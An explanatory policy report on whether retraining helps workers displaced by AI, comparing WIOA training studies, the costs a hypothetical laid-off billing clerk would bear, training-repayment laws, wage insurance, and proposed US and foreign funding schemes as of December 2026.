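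Matching can't account for motivation, but job-centre staff have to approve training, so enrolment doesn't depend only on a jobseeker's motivation. The researchers didn't match on past pay, but the gap in earnings between trainees from exposed jobs and their matches was only $80 a quarter before training. Staff may still have approved the people they thought most likely to succeed.

| Trainees | Average pay before, per quarter | Gain over matched jobseekers, per quarter |
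|---|---|---|
| Came from a more exposed job | $10,949 | $1,466 |
| Came from a less exposed job | $9,680 | $1,945 |
| Aimed at a more exposed job | $11,530 | $1,039 |
| Aimed at a less exposed job | $9,340 | $2,272 |

These amounts are in 2010 dollars and would be roughly 50% higher in today's dollars. For people from more exposed jobs, the gain was about 13% of their previous pay.

Hyman and colleagues report a 29% penalty for aiming at "AI-intensive" work, which they get by comparing $1,039 with $1,466. But the groups behind those two figures overlap, because many people left one exposed job and trained for another. Comparing people who aimed at more exposed jobs with people who aimed at less exposed ones gives a penalty of 54%. This may be partly because those who aimed at more exposed jobs had earned more to begin with and had less room to gain.

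An occupation is "AI-intensive" here if it scores above the median on a 2018 measure of how well its tasks suit machine learning, whether or not the job involves building or using AI. These occupations include customer-service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, but also machinists. Someone who trained to process insurance claims would count as moving into AI-intensive work, even if the course didn't cover AI.

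### What the sample leaves out

The main results cover 108,215 periods of training, all taken by people who had some pay in each of the three quarters before the programme and each of the three after it. Everyone in the sample therefore had work after training, so the study can't show whether training helped them find it. The sample also excludes people like a clerk who lost her job in January and enrolled in October, because she would have gone at least one full quarter without pay.

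The gains were nearly identical when the researchers included people with no earnings, so leaving them out probably didn't create the result. But an average that includes zero earnings combines the effects on employment and pay, so it doesn't isolate the effect on re-employment either.

Timing may have favoured the trainees. Those from exposed jobs spent about five quarters in the programme, while their matches spent about three. Displaced workers' pay tends to recover for a few years after a job loss, and the trainees' pay had almost six months longer to recover before the researchers measured it. The follow-up lasted only nine months, too short to show whether the gain persisted.

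The gains also came mostly from years when employers struggled to fill jobs. In a revised version of their paper with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues put the gain for people from exposed jobs at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. In the earlier version, they suggested that a certificate helps more when employers have to consider people they would normally reject. Both explanations could be right, since a clerk can change occupation more easily when hospitals and haulage firms are short of staff. Card, Kluve and Weber, by contrast, found that programmes did better in recessions.

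### Who is "AI retrainable"?

Hyman and colleagues call an occupation "AI retrainable" if its trainees, on average, did at least as well as the workers they were matched with in both the change in their pay and the change in the AI exposure of their work. By this definition, 25% to 40% of occupations qualify, depending on the measure of exposure. Among people who started in highly exposed jobs, the figure is only 21% to 23%.

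These percentages are less impressive than they seem. If training had no effect, a trainee would beat her match on pay about half the time and on exposure about half the time, and so on both about a quarter of the time. Among individual trainees from exposed jobs, the actual share was 26% to 28%, barely more than chance.

The researchers also ranked occupations on an AI Retrainability Index. Each move from one occupation to another contributes roughly this amount:

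contribution = extra change in AI exposure × extra pay gain

"Extra" means compared with the matched jobseekers, and the researchers rescale the pay gain to run from 0 to 1. If a paralegal becomes a claims clerk, with a rise of 0.5 in exposure and a rescaled pay gain of 0.6, the move contributes 0.30. If a support worker becomes a truck driver, with a fall of 0.5 in exposure and the same pay gain, the move contributes −0.30. If the driving job paid more, so that the rescaled pay gain was 0.9, the contribution would be −0.45. Higher pay for the driver therefore lowers the score of the occupation she left.

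The index helps identify people who move into more exposed work and earn more there, but it is a poor guide to who benefits from retraining. Only three of 23 broad occupational groups score above zero: legal, computer and mathematical, and arts and media. Office and administrative support ranks second from bottom. Its largest group, customer-service representatives, often went into truck driving and moving goods, which may have been a sensible choice for many of them.

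### The less favourable verdict

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million completed periods of WIOA participation between 2017 and 2023. Where the records were good enough to tell, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

Those figures are weak evidence about retraining because only about 5% of participants received any. The rest mostly received job matching and career advice, which help people find work they can already do. Returning to the same occupation is also a good result for someone whose skills employers still want.

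To judge whether people ended up better off, Jacobs and Canedy built a Retrainability Index that combines pay with how routine a person's work is:

score = 0.5W − 0.25C − 0.25M

W is the change in pay, C is the change in routine mental tasks and M is the change in routine manual tasks. Each can range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no change. The researchers first convert pay to a roughly logarithmic scale, so a 10% rise counts about the same for low and high earners.

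Suppose the billing clerk retrains as a medical assistant and her pay falls from $50,000 a year to $40,000. If quarterly pay in the records ran from $100 to $30,000, that loss would move her down the pay scale by 0.04. Suppose her new job also has fewer routine mental tasks (−0.30) and slightly more routine manual ones (+0.10). Her score is:

0.5 × (−0.04) − 0.25 × (−0.30) − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.03

Jacobs and Canedy treat any score above zero as a positive outcome, so the clerk would count as a success despite losing $10,000 a year. Someone whose pay rose from $1,000 a quarter to $5,000 would score 0.14 for pay alone. The index therefore favors people who start with very low pay, many of whom would have earned more later without any help.

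By this measure, 61% of trainees had a positive outcome, compared with 58% of other participants. The trainees' success came mostly from higher pay, with 76% earning more in real terms than before. Only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones. On average, their new jobs involved slightly more routine manual work than their old ones, which fits the fact that truck driving was the most common job after the programme, held by 16% of trainees.

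Whether trainees come out ahead of other participants depends on how the index is weighted. Jacobs and Canedy tried 500 random sets of weights on a tenth of the data, and their results imply that the order of the two groups reversed in about 70% of them. The order never changed in a second version of the index, which uses how routine work is in a person's industry instead of their occupation. But industry is a crude substitute, since it explains only 1% to 3% of the variation in how routine people's jobs became.

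### Bias and the missing comparison group

Jacobs and Canedy warn that their results are "almost certainly" too favourable. The index only scores people with recorded pay after the programme, so it leaves out those who finished without finding work. It also leaves out people who never officially left the programme. Only about 1% of records have enough information on occupations for the main version of the index, and those records may come from better-run local offices.

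The main analysis also has no comparison group. The 2023 trainees had previously earned about half as much as other participants, and many were probably in a temporary earnings slump known as Ashenfelter's dip. Jacobs and Canedy therefore don't claim that training caused the pay rises.

An appendix compares trainees with similar participants who hadn't trained, and the trainees' advantage disappears. Training lowered the average score by 0.009, while registered apprenticeships raised it by 0.038. The matches were imperfect, especially for apprentices.

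Apprenticeships also did well in the main analysis. About 71% of participants in registered apprenticeships had positive outcomes, as did 71% of those in training customised for an employer, compared with 59% in ordinary occupational courses. These were the highest rates apart from one category with only about 56 scored participants. But apprentices were 28 on average and more likely than other participants to have a job already. An apprenticeship is itself a job, so employers choose apprentices before the training begins, and some of the advantage may come from that selection.

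### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Trainees with pay in every quarter studied | All participants, about 5% of them trainees |
| Main comparison | Similar people who got only job-search help | The same people before the programme |
| Main outcome | Pay | Pay and routine work combined |
| What counts as adapting | Higher pay in work that is more exposed to AI | Higher pay, less routine work, or both |

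The two studies covered people with very different earnings. In 2010 dollars, trainees in the first study had earned about $10,300 a quarter on average, while the typical 2023 trainee in the second had earned only about $2,600. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a mean and the second a median. The first study also kept only people with steady earnings, while the second included young people who had barely started work.

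The two indexes' definitions of success can also conflict. A paralegal who becomes a claims clerk for higher pay is a success on the AI Retrainability Index but could be a failure on the other index if the new job is more routine.

Even the two matched results may be compatible. On the pay scale in the clerk's example, a 13% rise in pay adds only about 0.01 to a person's score. A small shift towards routine manual work, such as truck driving, would cancel that gain. Training could therefore have raised pay while slightly lowering the combined score.

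The trends over time also differ, but both can be true. The gain from training rose in the years to 2024, while the share of all participants with a positive outcome fell from 65% in the 2020 programme year to 48% in 2023. Most of those participants had no training, and the first study measured the gap between people with and without it, which can widen even while everyone does worse. High inflation in 2022 also reduced the real value of everyone's pay, which would lower a before-and-after score but largely cancel out of a comparison between two groups.

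The first study is better evidence on whether training raised pay, because it has a comparison group and a simple outcome. The second is better evidence that WIOA helps most of its users return to similar work. Neither study shows that training gets more people from exposed jobs into work, or that they regain their old salaries.

### Would a professional laid off in 2026 do as well?

Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, warns in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against concluding that "everyone should go do a job-training program." She notes that the trainees were mostly lower-income workers and may have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office.

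She puts their average pay at $40,000 a year in 2010 prices, or roughly $60,000 today. The results may therefore apply fairly well to the billing clerk on $50,000, particularly as customer-service representatives were the largest group among the most exposed trainees. If training raised the clerk's pay by 13% of her old salary, she would gain about $6,500 a year, just over half of the $12,500 she would lose if she fared like the displaced workers in Pennsylvania.

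Software developers and experienced accountants are much less like the people in the study. Trainees gained mainly by moving into less exposed occupations, and common destinations for WIOA trainees include truck driving and nursing. These jobs may pay more than support work, but they would usually pay less than software development. About 35% of the trainees from exposed jobs had college degrees, but the main results don't separate them from the rest. Jacobs and Canedy found that positive outcomes were less common among people with more education.

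Positive outcomes were also more common among younger people in their data, at 65% for those in their early twenties and 50% for those aged 55 to 59. The rate was 49% in the funding stream for people who had lost stable jobs, which a laid-off professional would normally join. These raw figures don't show that training itself works less well for older or better-paid people, because those people have more to lose.

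The job market may be the biggest difference. Employers were badly short of staff when trainees made their largest gains, but in late 2026 they are dismissing few people and hiring few. A certificate will be worth less now if it mainly helps when employers can't be choosy. If training works mainly by moving people out of exposed occupations, its value will depend on whether employers such as hospitals and haulage firms keep hiring.

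### Do courses in AI skills pay?

Athreya (2026) writes in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* that some firms are hiring more people who are proficient with AI. But demand for experienced users doesn't show that employers will pay more for a laid-off office worker with a certificate from a short course on using AI.

In August 2025, Hyman and colleagues described the research on AI reskilling as "virtually nonexistent". Their estimates for AI-intensive jobs don't fill this gap, because the researchers classify training by the trainee's target occupation rather than by course content. In the revised version of the paper, they attribute some of the recent gains to growth in programmes that build skills complementary to AI, but more to moves into less exposed work.

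Coding courses are the nearest older equivalent. Christopher Bollinger and Kenneth Troske evaluated one such programme, Code Louisville, and found that women did better than men, according to Hyman and colleagues. Even good results from coding courses would be an uncertain guide now, because AI agents can do much of the work that beginners were once hired to do.

A provider could test an AI course properly by offering places by lottery to laid-off office workers and tracking everyone's pay through state wage records. Some of those not selected should get a place on a different course, such as medical assisting, while the rest get only job-search help. Without that second course, a good result would show that training helped, but not whether teaching AI skills was the best use of the time.

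### When the target job changes during the course

Trainees from exposed jobs spent an average of about 15 months in the programme. At that pace, a clerk who enrolled in late 2025 would finish in early 2027. AI models have improved quickly since she chose her course. The job she is training for may still exist when she graduates, but employers may want fewer beginners to do it.

New graduates face a similar problem because they also have a recent qualification but no experience in the occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates in the degree subjects most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A clerk who retrains at 45 has a work record that a new graduate lacks, but fewer years to recover from a bad start.

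Public programmes were slow to adjust their courses even before generative AI. *Navigating Public Job Training* (2024) identifies 10,000 courses eligible for WIOA money that prepared people for occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected to shrink. Only two of the ten most common types of course led to the fastest-growing quarter of occupations. The projections covered 2020 to 2030, so they could not have reflected much of the effect of recent AI.

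An agency might try to avoid such mistakes by steering people away from occupations that rank high for AI exposure, but these rankings can be unreliable. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found this problem in rankings based on records of chatbot conversations. People in computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude but only 3.4% of US jobs. Such a ranking partly measures which workers use the chatbot, so an occupation could look safe simply because its workers have no access to it.

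Yin and Ogut illustrate the cost with a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. If an agency distributed the money using a ranking based on chatbot conversations, 39% would go to occupations that don't count as exposed once the ranking reflects the actual workforce. An agency choosing target jobs could make the same error and send people into work that AI is about to change. It would do better to check several rankings against recent hiring, and to repeat the check before each new class starts.

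Training with an employer reduces this risk, because the employer has a reason to teach the skills it needs now and can change the training as the job changes. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) studied state grants that pay firms to train their own staff. Compared with similar firms, those that received grants kept growing for a long time afterwards and asked for lower skills in their job advertisements. Firms that apply for training money may already be planning to expand, so the grants may not explain all of the growth. But the advertisements suggest that firms able to train people become more willing to hire those who don't yet have the skills, as is the case for most office workers who change occupation.

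## Who pays for retraining, and what could change that?

Dismissed workers who retrain usually bear most of the cost themselves, and much of it comes after the course ends. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a billing clerk earns $50,000 a year plus $10,000 in benefits, mainly health insurance. Her employer dismisses her, she trains full-time for six months as a medical assistant, and she starts a $40,000 job as soon as she finishes.

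| | Cost | What might cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' lost pay | $25,000 | Severance ($12,000) and unemployment benefit ($12,500) |
| Six months' lost benefits | $5,000 | Usually nothing |
| Course fee | $4,000 | A public voucher or an employer's training fund |
| Pay cut of $10,000 a year for five years | $50,000 | Usually nothing |
| Total | $84,000 | $28,500 at best |

Even with every kind of help, the clerk bears $55,500, about two-thirds of the total, and with unemployment benefit alone she bears $71,500. The help covers most of what she loses in the first six months, but she bears all of the pay cut that follows.

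Unemployment benefit typically replaces about half of a worker's old pay, up to a cap. It lasts up to 26 weeks, and the amount and duration vary by state, as Blake (2026) notes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. States generally expect claimants to look for work but excuse those on approved courses, so the clerk could lose her benefit by enrolling on a course that isn't approved. Some eligible people never claim. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment.

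Employers fund these benefits through a payroll tax, which is generally higher for firms whose former staff claim more. So an employer already pays something for each dismissal, but far less than the clerk loses.

Health insurance is harder to replace. If the clerk keeps her old employer's plan under COBRA, a federal law, she has to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as her own. Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term programme for unemployed Americans. Brookings adds that people who switch plans may lose access to their doctors.

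### How long a course takes to pay for itself

The clerk's pay cut comes from losing her job, and she might face it whether or not she takes a course. To decide whether to take one, she should compare its cost with what it would add to her pay.

The matched study of WIOA trainees from AI-exposed jobs found a gain of about $1,470 a quarter in 2010 dollars, for people who had earned about $40,000 a year. If a course costs such a person six months' pay, or $20,000, the time to break even is:

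$20,000 ÷ $1,470 a quarter = 13.6 quarters, or about 3.4 years

This is an illustration, not a forecast for any real course. The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost to the worker | Years to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Six months without pay, free course | $20,000 | 3.4 |
| The same, plus $3,500 in tuition | $23,500 | 4.0 |
| Employer pays her for three of the six months, free course | $10,000 | 1.7 |
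| Employer pays her for all six months, but she pays $3,500 in tuition | $3,500 | 0.6 |
| Six months without pay, free course, but the gain shrinks steadily to zero over ten years | $20,000 | 4.3 |

Paid study time helps far more than free tuition, but it is also the support employers have the least reason to offer workers they are about to dismiss.

The $20,000 is probably too high for someone who has just lost her job, since she couldn't have gone straight back to work at her old pay. If she would otherwise have spent three months looking for work and then taken a job at $32,000 a year, six months of study would cost her only $8,000 in wages. She would recover that in 1.4 years.

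Evening classes would let her keep a job and lose no pay while she studied. But six months of full-time study is about 1,040 hours, all unpaid, which would take two years at ten hours a week.

Whether a worker gains from retraining can depend on her age. If she starts the free course at 62 and retires at 65, she has two and a half years to benefit and ends up $5,300 worse off. If she starts at 60, she gains about $6,500 if the increase in her pay lasts, but only $500 if it fades over ten years, and tuition would turn that $500 into a loss. A 35-year-old has plenty of time to recover the cost, though a pay increase that fades this way is worth at most $29,400 in total at any age.

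### Contracts that make workers repay their training

An employer that pays for a course can sometimes use a training repayment agreement, which requires the worker to repay some or all of the cost if she leaves within a set period. For example, if the employer pays $4,000 and reduces the debt evenly over two years, a worker who leaves after one year owes $2,000.

These contracts can reduce the risk Becker described, that a rival will hire the worker once she is trained, but the debt can also discourage her from taking a better job. Making her repay the cost would be especially harsh if the company replaced her with software after training her.

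No general federal rule stops employers from making workers repay training costs if they leave. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in April 2024 that would have banned some of these repayment agreements, but courts blocked it, and the agency stopped defending it in September 2025. States including California and New York have since restricted such agreements, according to WilmerHale's *It’s a TRAP! California and New York Restrict “Stay-or-Pay” Provisions* (2026).

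California's AB 692, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars most contracts that make a worker repay her employer when she leaves. It makes an exception for tuition towards an accredited degree from an outside institution, provided the degree is useful to other employers and isn't required for the worker's current job. The employer must put the terms in a separate contract, state the amount in advance, charge no more than it paid and reduce the debt over time. It can't collect if it dismisses her for anything except misconduct. A worker can sue for her losses or $5,000, whichever is greater.

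New York enacted a similar law, the Trapped at Work Act, in December 2025. In February 2026 legislators narrowed it to employees, leaving out interns and contractors, and delayed it by a year, so it should take effect on 19 December 2026. Workers can't sue under it, but the state's labour department can fine an employer $1,000 to $5,000 for each person affected.

In both states, a company that pays for the clerk's degree and later gives her job to an AI agent can't make her repay the tuition. California employers also can't charge her for an in-house course on supervising the agent, since that isn't an outside degree. But the exception may be too narrow for most retraining. A six-month certificate isn't a degree either, so a California employer that paid for one couldn't recover the money if she left the next day, and it might not offer the course. The law is too new for anyone to know how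 often employers hold back courses for this reason.

Other states have different rules on contracts that make workers repay training costs if they leave. Connecticut has banned such contracts as a condition of employment since 1985, at firms with at least 26 employees. Colorado allows repayment only for training that goes beyond normal on-the-job instruction, and the debt must fall over no more than two years. Wyoming lets an employer recover the full cost from someone who leaves within two years of starting. Washington State now exempts only a narrow category of written agreements to repay educational expenses, according to the California Workplace Law Blog. Indiana and Pennsylvania restrict agreements with certain healthcare workers, which matters because many trainees move into health care.

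### Who could pay for the months of study

With longer notice of a layoff, the employer pays wages for longer before the worker has to live on savings. For someone earning $50,000 a year, 60 days' notice is worth about $8,200 and 90 days' notice about $12,300. Longer notice helps workers retrain only if the employer releases them from work to study, or if they can at least choose and book a course before their pay stops.

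California considered much stronger versions of SB 951, its new law on AI and layoff notices, than the one it passed. An early version required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). By June 2026 the bill's sponsors had reduced the notice period to 60 days and raised the threshold to 50 workers. The June version still gave displaced workers at employers with more than 100 staff the first chance to bid for other jobs there, according to the legislative analysis *SB 951* (2026) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

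Legislators removed both provisions before Governor Newsom signed the bill. The law requires employers to add information to notices they already had to send, including which job functions they will automate. It does not change who pays for retraining. The right to bid first might have helped the clerk more than a voucher, since a move within the company would have spared her the unpaid months.

Singapore pays for part of those months directly. Since 2025, citizens aged 40 and over on approved full-time courses have been able to claim half their recent average pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months. In the payback example, half pay would reduce the worker's cost to $10,000 and the time to break even to 1.7 years. An American on unemployment benefit may get about as much for six months, but Singapore's allowance lasts much longer and lets the worker leave a shrinking occupation before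 she is dismissed. It will take several more years to learn whether recipients end up with higher pay.

Short-time work divides the cost between the employer, the state and the worker. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, a firm with too little work cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces about 60% of employees' lost net pay, or 67% for parents. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But demand recovered after that crisis. If AI has permanently taken over billing questions, shorter hours only postpone the dismissal of the clerk who answered them, unless she uses the time to train.

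Since 2024 Germany has had a separate benefit for this situation, the *Qualifizierungsgeld*. It replaces the same share of net pay for employees who train because structural change threatens their jobs, and the employer pays for the course. It covers people the firm intends to keep, so it supports redeployment but doesn't help anyone already dismissed. It requires an agreement with staff representatives or, in small firms, a declaration by the employer.

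### Sweden's job security councils

Employers and unions in Sweden jointly run job security councils, which employers fund under collective agreements. The council for salaried staff in private firms, TRR, covers more than 30,000 companies, and its counterpart for manual workers covers more than 100,000, according to TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD. Because every member firm contributes, an employer doesn't pay the whole cost in the year it dismisses people.

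When a company plans layoffs, it alerts the council, whose staff visit the workplace and match each person with a counsellor. Help can start during the notice period. Depending on age and length of service, workers may also get money on top of unemployment benefit to replace some of their lost pay. These payments can be quite generous for people over 40, according to Government Executive (2017).

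The best available test of the counselling, Andersson (2018), found little sign that it helped people into work. The study compared manual workers who narrowly met the eligibility rules with others who narrowly missed them. These workers had been with their employers only a short time. Long-serving office staff might benefit more, because they are less practised at job hunting and TRR's advisers know their part of the labour market, but the study can't show that.

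The councils would be hard to copy in the United States. TUAC stresses that they build on Sweden's protections against dismissal and cannot replace them. They also depend on collective agreements that cover most of the workforce. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that American unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with a union. Few American office workers belong to one now, so the unions would have to build most of the system from scratch.

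Sweden also has a public scheme for longer courses. Since 2022, it has let experienced workers study for up to 44 weeks on as much as 80% of their pay, subject to a cap.

### Wage insurance for the pay cut afterwards

The largest item in the clerk's ledger is five years of lower pay. Wage insurance covers part of it by paying a displaced worker a share of the difference between her old and new wages for a limited time. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers aged 50 and over could choose it in place of training:

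annual payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay), for up to two years

If the clerk were old enough, she would get $5,000 a year, half of her $10,000 annual loss. Two years of payments would cover a fifth of her five-year loss. The scheme's latest rules capped total payments at $10,000 and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so many laid-off software developers would have received nothing.

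*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. People who lost their jobs just after turning 50 could get wage insurance, while otherwise similar people who were slightly younger could not. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the study used a comparison group of workers whose TAA petitions had failed. They faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance at any age.

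effect of wage insurance = jump at age 50 with an approved petition − jump at age 50 with a denied petition

For instance, if employment rose by 4 percentage points at age 50 in the approved group and fell by 8 in the denied group, the effect would be 12 points.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. Eligible workers earned $18,260 more (in 2010 dollars) over four years, a gain of 27%, before counting the insurance payments. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay, mostly in the fourth year.

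The payments worked mainly by getting people back to work about three months sooner. They didn't change the share who eventually found a job. They also didn't lead people to switch industries more often, as early supporters had hoped. Starting pay was no lower, despite a worry that subsidizing lower pay would push people into worse jobs. This is probably because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so returning quickly made up for being less choosy.

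Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculate that the scheme more than paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. This might not hold for a programme covering every laid-off office worker. TAA participants could draw unemployment benefits for unusually long periods, so the government saved more by getting them back to work than it would with someone on a 26-week claim. In a bigger scheme, subsidised workers could also take jobs from other applicants, which the calculation leaves out.

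The $18,260 estimate comes from layoffs where the researchers expected many people to know about wage insurance and use it. Stricter and looser versions of that condition gave estimates from about $12,000 to $22,000. The effects did not differ by education, which is mildly encouraging for office workers, but they apply only to people aged about 50.

Wage insurance has had disappointing results elsewhere, in large part because few workers used it. A Canadian trial offered to cover 75% of the pay cut for two years, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the effects were modest. In the American programme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than that to find them. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and few applied.

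*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of TAA records from Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better choice for most people near retirement. A 35-year-old whose occupation is disappearing has more to gain from a technical course, and could in principle use wage insurance as well.

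The United States has had no federal wage insurance for newly displaced workers since Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapsed in 2022. Third Way, a think tank, proposes a national scheme. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) estimates the cost of a related plan for workers affected by AI.

### Levies, tax credits and taxes on AI

A training levy charges all employers to fund courses, so a firm that trains people no longer subsidises rivals that don't. The UK charges large employers 0.5% of their payroll above a threshold. On the clerk's salary, that rate would raise $250 a year, enough to fund a $4,000 course annually for one worker in 16. Adding six months of pay and benefits would bring the total to $34,000 per worker, and the levy would then cover one worker in 136.

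Employers can also redirect the money, as they did in Britain. After the levy began in 2017, apprenticeship starts fell, and a growing share went to older staff and higher-level courses, including management training for people who already had good jobs.

A bill from House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead give US employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The credit for a $4,000 course would be $1,200, which wouldn't change the company's decision in the earlier retrain-or-replace example, where retraining the clerk cost $3,000 more than dismissing her. A course in contract renewals probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because the credit is for subjects such as machine learning and prompt writing. Most of the money would go to upskilling people who keep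 their jobs.

Several proposals would charge AI companies. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens (units of text that AI models process) they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise if unemployment passed 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The bill is therefore mainly meant to restore total employment, and it would do less to help displaced workers, such as clerks, regain their old salaries.

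Casar also says the tax would save jobs by making automation less attractive. The effect would probably be tiny at the initial rates. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, where AI costs 30% as much as a worker, a 3% rise in the price of AI would reduce the share of jobs that firms automate from 70% to 69.1%. The tax would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs, whereas the tax in their model applies only to automated jobs.

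Senator Brian Schatz's plan comes closest to covering the clerk's losses. In February he was drafting a tax on AI revenue to fund retraining with a living stipend and health benefits, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Few other proposals would pay for health insurance during retraining.

Private funding is small by comparison. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* reports that Raise Us, a fund former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched in 2026, has $500 million and partners including Bank of America and Anthropic. That would be about $3,500 for each of the 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI from January to November. Like Verizon's fund, it could pay for courses but not replace months of lost wages.

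### A right to retraining

A legal right to retraining would require employers to pay for it before they could end a job. France already has such a right for workers at large firms. Employers with at least 1,000 staff must normally offer redeployment leave to workers they make redundant for economic reasons. The leave lasts between four months and a year, or longer for some courses, and includes training or help with the job search. Once her notice period ends, the worker receives at least 65% of her old pay. Six months at that rate would give the clerk $16,250 of the $25,000 she would otherwise lose.

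The right is only as useful as the course and the jobs it leads to. It also does not cover temporary staff whose contracts expire or graduates who were never hired.

### What employers object to

Employers argue that they will hire fewer people if dismissing them costs more. This objection matters here because AI seems to have reduced hiring of young people more than it has increased dismissals. A company that expected to owe six months of retraining to any clerk it laid off might buy software instead of hiring one. Research on job protection generally finds that it reduces both hiring and firing, with no clear effect on total employment.

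Spreading the cost of retraining is the best answer to the concern that charging firms for layoffs discourages hiring. Under a payroll levy or a Swedish-style council, a firm's bill doesn't jump when it lets someone go, so it has less reason to avoid recruiting. But it also has less reason to avoid layoffs, which the charge was meant to discourage. Tax-funded wage insurance has the same drawback. Policymakers have to choose between discouraging layoffs and protecting new hiring, and protecting hiring seems more urgent because junior hiring is already weak.

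A second objection is that firms will meet any training requirement with the cheapest course available. If the rule is badly written, they could comply by giving workers access to an online library. Tying payments to completion would help a little. A fund could also use state wage records to publish what each provider's trainees earn a year later, and stop paying for courses that don't raise earnings. Because trainees' pay also depends on the local job market, the fund would need to compare them with similar workers who didn't take the course.

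It is also very hard to prove that AI caused a particular dismissal. SB 951 applies when AI replaces jobs "in whole or in substantial part", so employers can dispute whether it covers a given layoff. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that the June version put burdens on AI-related layoffs that didn't apply to economic layoffs of the same size.

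Any benefit or charge that depends on the stated reason for a layoff would also change the reasons employers give. In a Resume.org survey that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders respond to it better than to other explanations. They would presumably stop if naming AI cost them $10,000 per worker, while a subsidy for naming it would greatly increase the layoffs attributed to AI.

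Helping every displaced worker, whatever the cause, would avoid this problem. It would prevent the delays that kept people out of TAA and treat a clerk replaced by software the same as one whose company lost a big customer. It would cost more, but the increase would be limited. About 1.1 million long-serving US workers lose their jobs each year, so wage insurance with TAA's $10,000 cap would cost at most $11 billion for each year's group.

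### What is law and what is only proposed

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the year's proposals as "a soup, not a plan". The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Where | Status | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 692 | California | In force since January 2026 | Limits what workers repay for training |
| Trapped at Work Act | New York | Enacted, due in force 19 December 2026 | Limits what workers repay for training |
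| Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act | Connecticut | In force since October 2026 | Adds AI disclosure to layoff notices |
| SB 951 | California | Signed, in force from July 2027 | Adds AI disclosure to layoff notices |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | US Senate | Pending | Income while retraining, wider unemployment benefits |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | US House | Pending | Tax on AI companies to fund public jobs |
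| Gottheimer and Lawler's tax credit | US House | Pending | Refunds part of employers' AI training costs |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | US Senate | Pending | Better data, and a study of rapid retraining |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | US Senate and House | Pending | Requires employers to report AI-related layoffs |

The measures that have passed require disclosure or limit repayment, but none gives dismissed workers money to live on while they study. California may do more, because in May Newsom ordered state agencies to review severance, unemployment insurance and training programmes.

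The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would move more of the cost away from the worker than the other federal bills would. Senator Ron Wyden introduced it in October with three other Democrats. According to Blake, people displaced by technology could get up to 26 extra weeks of "Transition Wages" while they retrain, and the bill also includes income support for up to two years and a trial of tuition aid. If the extra weeks paid the same rate as ordinary unemployment benefit, the clerk would get another $12,500 and could take a year-long course. But she would still face the problem of proving that technology had displaced her.

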